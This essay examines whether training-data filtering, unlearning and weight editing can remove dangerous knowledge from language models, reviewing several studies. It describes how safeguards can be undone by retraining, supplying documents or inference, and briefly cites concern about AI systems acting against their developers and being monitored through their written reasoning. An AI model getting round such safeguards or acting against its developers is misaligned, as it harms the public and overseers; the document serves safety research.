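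An immediate answer isn't pure recall, since a network can do a lot of computation before it produces a word. The questions were also multiple-choice, and one that asks for a fact requires little reasoning. Planning an experiment would require more. With those limits, the results support the first premise of the removal argument for biology exams, where models that lacked the relevant fact could seldom reason their way to it. But Li and colleagues' results suggest a problem for the third premise. If supplying the right facts improves a model's answers this much, a user with the right documents may be able to make up for the model's missing knowledge.

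### Finding the weights that serve memory

The second premise of the removal argument is that a developer can take out knowledge and leave a model's other abilities intact. This would be easier if the model stored facts in different weights from those it uses to reason. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, looked for such a division (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*).

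Their method is based on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. If someone then changes the weights slightly in some direction, the loss usually rises, and the curvature in that direction determines how fast:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of change)²

Reciting a memorised passage word for word depends on very precise weights, so the curvature for that passage is high. But the researchers averaged the curvature over many texts, which reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction in the weights helps with the grammar of all 1,000 texts and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. Another direction serves only to recite one poem. Its curvature is 100 for the poem and 0 for every other text, so its average is only 0.1. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few texts use that direction.

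The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights and public training text, in four steps:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each block of weights, they recorded the signals going in and how sensitive the loss was to the signals coming out.
2. They split each block into components. A component responds to one pattern in the incoming signals and produces one pattern in the outgoing ones.
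3. They estimated each component's curvature as a × g, where a is the average squared strength of its input pattern and g is the average squared sensitivity of the loss to its output pattern.
4. They ranked the components, kept the highest until these made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

The edit changed blocks in only three of the model's 32 layers. Before the edit, the model could exactly complete nearly all of a set of passages it had memorised from its training text. Afterwards it could complete 3.4 per cent of them. The effect on other abilities varied widely.

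| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

On one set of trivia questions, the edit lowered the model's score from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when it could read a relevant article. It affected rare facts most. The model's knowledge of countries' largest cities hardly changed, while its score on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent. Specialist knowledge is also rare in most training text, so it may be similarly vulnerable. But the edit could not remove one specialism while keeping another.

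The result for logical reasoning is less clear than it looks in the table. On a test of spotting logical fallacies, the model kept 96 per cent of its score, which fell from 54 to 52 per cent. But guessing would score about 50, so the model had almost no ability to lose. A puzzle about who is lying gives better evidence, because the model scored 82.4 per cent on it before the edit and 82.8 afterwards. The model lost much more on tasks that involve keeping count. Its score for counting the objects in a list fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent.

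### What the loss of arithmetic shows

Logic survived the edit, but arithmetic could fail even though it also follows general rules. In one example, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original then gave the correct total of 260, while the edited model gave 220.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate with a precise mechanism that it uses for little else. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an introduction to the research, compares the first possibility to people's use of multiplication tables. If so, what looked like reasoning was partly stored knowledge. If the second explanation is right, the edit destroyed a real ability to calculate because the mechanism behind it was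 specialised.

The experiment can't distinguish between them, because curvature measures how widely a model uses its weights, not whether they contain a fact or a method. An expert's procedures are also specialised, so removing the facts of a field might also remove a method for interpreting a particular laboratory test. Removal would then be more effective than we would estimate by counting lost facts. It could also remove a useful method that happens to share the same weights.

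The edit may also have hidden some knowledge without destroying it. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back. They also don't show that larger models divide their abilities in the same way.

### A cognitive core

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed removing some of the knowledge from language models and keeping what he calls the "cognitive core", which would reason well but look up most facts. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, quoted by Goodfire, he argued that models do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet and might do better with less memory.

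The edited OLMo model gives some support to the idea that knowledge and reasoning can be separated, since it lost many facts but kept much of its ability to reason logically. Li and colleagues also found that methods of reasoning can carry over between subjects. When they trained a small model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, its score on science questions rose from 37.1 to 42.0 per cent. Training it on solutions to science and engineering problems instead raised the score only to 40.5 per cent.

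But the model in that experiment already knew a good deal of science, so the result doesn't show how well the same methods would work without that knowledge. A critic of the cognitive core can object that reasoning depends on the examples and abstractions that would be removed. Looking up a definition of energy, for instance, would not replace what a physicist has learned from solving problems. The model's trouble with arithmetic raises a similar concern, that an ability that seems general may depend on specialised parts.

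A defender of the core can reply that it should keep abstractions and discard only particulars, such as dates and drug doses. That is reasonable in principle, but no one has shown where one ends and the other begins. Someone who has never studied particular diseases is unlikely to have a good general idea of how diseases present. A model may be able to discard the examples after learning the abstraction from them, but that is different from never training on them.

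Even a successful cognitive core would be a mixed result for safety. It would show that developers can separate a large store of knowledge from reasoning, as the second premise requires. But a model built to reason well from documents would also be good at using them to rebuild the expertise it lacked, unless its developer could control what it read.

### How models differ from human experts

A language model has a far broader memory than any person. According to Goodfire, Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, can reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from a short prompt. More importantly, one model may know chemistry, statistics, programming and cell biology. The chemists who imagined running Soviet agriculture had little relevant knowledge, whereas a model without virology would still know most of the neighbouring subjects. A model may therefore lose less than studies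 of people outside their speciality suggest.

However, a person who knows the rules of chess can usually follow them on an unfamiliar board, while the models in the chess study often could not. If a model's grasp of general rules depends on familiar examples, removing its knowledge of a subject might weaken its reasoning about that subject more than forgetting the same facts would weaken a person's.

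Models can also work much faster than people. A chess player examines only a few positions a minute, but a developer can run many copies of a model at once and let each reason at length. But speed doesn't always make up for a lack of familiar patterns. In the unfamiliar positions, GPT-5's average move still lost almost three pawns' worth of advantage after the equivalent of 50 pages of reasoning.

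A model can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 64 attempts give a 96 per cent chance of at least one success, but someone still has to recognise which attempt succeeded. When Thapa and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each medical question 64 times and took its most common answer, its overall score rose only from 44.4 to 46.0 per cent. A programmer can often check a proposed solution by running the code, but in a laboratory each check may take days and use up materials. A model's ability to produce thousands of suggestions is therefore much less useful if its user can test only a few.

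## What knowledge removal takes away from a model's expertise

To find out what a language model loses without training on a subject, researchers can compare two models that differ only in their training data. Several teams have done this, mostly with small models and simple tests, and found that a model can lose much of its knowledge of one subject and keep its other abilities. It is harder to establish whether the model also loses expertise in that subject, because few of the tests resemble an expert's work.

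### Leaving a subject out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to see whether filtering the training text could keep them from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a warning list. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A strict version removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training text. In the last phase of training, a milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless, so that the training text would still include plenty of ordinary science. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

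O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would probably also know. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did worse than an unfiltered model on both versions, and no better than chance on the second. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

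However, the unfiltered model wasn't an expert either. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50 per cent on the original questions, barely better than always picking the longest answer. The experiment shows that filtering can stop a model from acquiring a beginner's knowledge of a subject, but not what filtering would do to a model that would otherwise have become an expert.

The third premise of the removal argument also requires that the knowledge be hard to put back. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, the models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model had failed after less than a tenth as much training. The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, and that an attacker who could train on that many could probably train on more.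 They expect good text to be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and actually dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had a classifier score every document for harmful content and removed those above a threshold. They report that this reduced a model's performance on WMDP questions by 33 per cent relative to chance. Accuracy itself fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one was 5.8 points above it:

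(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

To see what this means in terms of knowledge, suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 4

On this assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in 100 and the filtered one knew about 8. Filtering removed a third of what the model knew, but it had known very little to begin with. Chen and colleagues could have filtered more aggressively, but the model would then have done worse, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, it had no significant loss in those subjects, or in general knowledge, programming and prose.

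Deciding which documents to remove was also hard. One of Chen and colleagues' classifiers did best on test documents written by a language model, but it did not help with real text. When they added it as a second check after another classifier, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one.

Two methods from 2026 are more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model needed only a seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as they did. Anthropic's localisation method, which gives each subject its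 own group of neurons, removed a subject about as well as filtering did, in models of up to 5 billion weights. In both studies, removal had a larger effect on larger models. But Anthropic measured only how well its models predicted the next word. A model that doesn't know the vocabulary of virology will predict a virology paper badly, but that doesn't show whether it could still help with an experiment.

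### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Whoever writes a multiple-choice question does part of an expert's work by deciding what to ask and which answers to consider. A researcher whose cell culture has died has to think of possible causes, choose which to test first and decide when to start again. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure factual knowledge, and that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

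Scores can also rise without a model learning anything true. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them even less reliable, but the models' scores on the WMDP questions often went up. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models pick answers that sounded right.

People who know the facts of a subject usually know much else about it. Children who did well on the football quiz, for example, had probably also watched a lot of football. Removing knowledge from a model can break that connection. If a developer makes a model unlearn the particular facts that a quiz covers, the model's score falls, but it may keep the methods and typical cases that make up much of expertise. Filtering is less likely to have this problem because discarding a paper also discards the methods and case descriptions in it, so a quiz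 may even understate what filtering removes.

The closest thing to a test of expert work comes from computer security. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material about hacking from the training text and practice tasks while keeping general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on a test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the model failed twice as often as the similar version but still completed most of them. It also did better than its predecessor. These are the company's own figures, and no one has independently verified them.

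Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of relevant text. But hacking also draws heavily on general programming, which the company wanted to keep, and testing a program gives immediate feedback, so a model can find some weaknesses by trial and error. Trial and error is much slower in a laboratory, so the result provides little evidence about how well a model without virology knowledge would do there.

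### Jerry Wei's objections

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X in 2026 that the company had considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons but decided against it. He acknowledged that a model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject would be of little use even to someone who stole its weights. But removing only information directly related to such weapons had relatively small effects. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools.

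Wei gave no figures. Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the claims left important questions open. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how carefully it had built the filter, and whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or realistic tasks. He also asked how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost, and whether anyone had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own experiments, adding general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

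O'Brien also suggested that a developer could reduce the harm to science by giving most users a filtered model and training a copy on the removed material for scientists who register in advance. With localisation, the developer could produce both versions from a single training run.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A 2.9-point drop in accuracy is relatively small, as Wei said, even though it was a third of what Chen and colleagues' model knew. Wei and O'Brien also applied different standards. O'Brien tested whether a small model lacked certain facts, while Wei wanted assurance that a much stronger model with tools could not help an attacker. Wei's warning about harm to science is plausible, especially since Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly affected ordinary chemistry and biology. But no one outside Anthropic can tell how great the harm would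 be without the company's data.

Wei's point about tools has better public evidence. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models those questions with and without the abstract. The models did well when they could read the abstract. But the questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract in view, so this shows only that the models could find an answer in a paragraph, not that they could use a whole library as a specialist would.

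At the time, O'Brien and colleagues thought a model with a search tool would add little, because a person could use the same tool without the model. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he had been too focused on the chatbots of summer 2025. He can write code himself but gets a lot of help from models that run his experiments around the clock. He now considers his original paper too optimistic about filtering for models whose weights anyone can download.

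### Working out what is missing

Even without documents, a model may be able to work out a missing fact from what it still knows. If it knows A and B, and together they imply C, then deleting C alone has no lasting effect, because the model can infer C again. Take three facts about boiling water:

- A: The boiling point of water falls by about 1 °C for every 300 metres above sea level.
- B: La Paz, in Bolivia, is about 3,600 metres above sea level.
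- C: Water boils at about 88 °C in La Paz.

If a developer deletes only C, the model can still work it out by dividing 3,600 by 300 and subtracting the result, 12, from 100. Deleting A would make the model worse at giving advice about cooking in the mountains, and deleting B would damage its knowledge of geography. Removing its ability to divide or draw conclusions would make it useless for most purposes. The developer could also try to train it to reason normally except when the conclusion is C. But neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so such an exception is hard to make reliable, and someone might get around it by asking how hot a cup of tea can be in La Paz.

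This argument is strongest when the removed subject overlaps with others that the model keeps. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could reconstruct a secret design partly because they knew the related physics, although they also relied on test results from the laboratory. A fact with few connections to other knowledge is much safer to delete.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) distinguishes information that is very hard to rediscover from information that a model could probably recover with enough thinking time. It puts biology, especially virology, in the first group, along with most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that made it. The second group includes known types of software vulnerability and known persuasion strategies. Moonshot's result is consistent with this division but can't confirm it.

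Roger is mainly worried about AI systems that might act against their developers. He thinks the second kind of information is worth removing too, because a model that has to work something out in writing gives the people monitoring it a chance to notice. This helps a company that runs the model on its own computers, but not if attackers can download the model and run it themselves.

Defenders of removal can reply that much expert knowledge comes from experiments and doesn't follow from anything the model has kept. Still, some missing measurements are easy to estimate. Propanol comes between ethanol and butanol in the series of straight-chain alcohols. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and butanol at 118 °C, so a chemist who had forgotten propanol's boiling point could take the average, 98 °C, and be wrong by only about one degree. But the same method fails for melting points. Ethanol melts at −114 °C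 and butanol at −90 °C, which gives an average of −102 °C, while propanol actually melts at −126 °C. Without the measurements, the chemist wouldn't know which of the two estimates to trust.

Long derivations also take time and allow errors to build up. If each step has the same probability p of being right, and one wrong step makes the result wrong, the chance of a correct result after n steps is pⁿ.

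| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

This protection weakens as models improve, since raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 per cent makes a derivation of 50 steps nearly eight times as likely to succeed. Checking helps as well. Suppose a model gets 95 per cent of steps right, notices nine out of ten of its errors and repeats those steps until it finds no fault. Its effective success rate per step is then

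0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.995

and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8 to about 77 per cent. In experimental science, however, checking a step may require the very measurement that is missing.

### What unlearning does to reasoning

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to an existing model, but it often hides knowledge instead of removing it. Roger and Aghyad Deeb tested several unlearning methods on four sets of facts. For the three sets that the models had learned in their original training, most of the apparently forgotten knowledge was still in the weights. The fourth set contained invented birthdays that they taught the models afterwards. Once they corrected an error in this set, unlearning did seem to remove the birthdays. Experiments with invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from ordinary training.

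Models that write out their reasoning before they answer pose a further problem. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested a standard method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes the unwanted material. The models then answered far fewer WMDP questions correctly. However, in 19.7 per cent of cases their written reasoning still contained relevant information, such as a correct argument against one of the wrong options. The models also became much worse at difficult mathematics and science questions. After a different unlearning method, one model got every question wrong on all three tests in the study.

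Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that also acts on the written reasoning and uses worked mathematics problems to preserve the model's ability to reason. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested this method by trying to make models forget fictional authors. The models' reasoning collapsed on at least 95 per cent of questions about those authors. For example, they repeated a phrase endlessly and never reached an answer. Maccoby and Wang were promoting a rival method, and these results don't show that the models also broke down on other subjects. Their own method avoided the collapse by checking the model's reasoning for forbidden information and redirecting that reasoning, but it doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still there.

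These failures don't prove that reasoning depends on the unwanted knowledge. Solving a mathematics problem doesn't require facts about viruses, so the model probably got worse because the method disturbed weights used for many purposes. Deleting little-used weights damaged arithmetic in the Goodfire experiment, perhaps for a similar reason. Filtering avoids this kind of damage, but researchers have tested it mainly on models too small to reason well. We don't know whether a strong model trained without any text about a field would also reason less well about it.

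### Written knowledge and laboratory skill

Even a model with no knowledge removed can pass on only part of what an expert can do. In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Only four of the 77 people with language models completed the core series (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

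Both groups had access to far more written biology than a student reads for a degree, but about 94 per cent of participants still did not finish, so written knowledge was evidently not enough. They probably lacked some tacit skills, such as handling cells without contaminating them, though they also had limited time to learn.

The trial used models available in the summer of 2025, and newer ones may be more useful for teaching. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants were also novices. A trained biologist who has the manual skills but doesn't know a particular method might get much more out of the same model, and would lose more if a developer removed the model's knowledge of that method.

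### Which forms of knowledge removal can take away

Isolated facts are the easiest form of expert knowledge to remove, because they tend to appear in relatively few documents and a quiz shows whether a model still has them. But they are also the easiest to replace, because a user can look up a missing fact, such as which nerve runs through the carpal tunnel, and tell the model.

Removal gives more protection for empirical results, provided they are hard to find and hard to estimate. If a result is available online, removing it helps only while the model can't search and its user can't supply the source. If the result exists only in a few restricted reports, a model that has never read them can't recover it quickly. A model that reasons well may still estimate values that vary smoothly, like the boiling points of the alcohols.

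Problem schemas should be harder to restore than single facts, because people learn them from many cases, and filtering removes the cases along with the facts. One of the exams Rathi and Radford used consists of clinical questions, many of which require recognising a disease from a description of a patient. Their models' chance-level scores suggest that filtering prevented them from learning these schemas, although a model with only 1.8 billion weights would not have learned them well anyway. Chess players lost only about one standard deviation of skill outside their openings, because they still had schemas for the rest of the game. A model may likewise be able to use schemas from a neighbouring subject. It might also build new ones if given enough cases to read, and Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once. None of these experiments tested how well a model can build schemas this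 way.

Written procedures are much like facts, since a model that can't remember a protocol can usually follow one that its user supplies. The ability to adapt a protocol is harder to remove. Roger points out that some skills consist partly of patterns that a developer could in principle remove, such as the syntax of a programming language. But a model can also learn from other fields how to trace a fault.

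Most tacit skill never gets into the training text, so a developer has little of it to remove. A model can't feel how hard to press on a needle, and its user has to learn that by practice. If someone has put part of a skill into words, as in a checklist or the transcript of a training video, a filter can remove that part like any other text.

Removal works least well on general methods, such as designing a controlled experiment or looking for rival explanations. These methods appear throughout scientific writing and elsewhere, so no filter could remove them without discarding a large share of what makes a model useful. Roger makes a similar point about allowed knowledge that someone puts to a forbidden use. For example, a model that can help a student plan a fair comparison of two fertilisers has learned a method that works equally well in a dangerous experiment.
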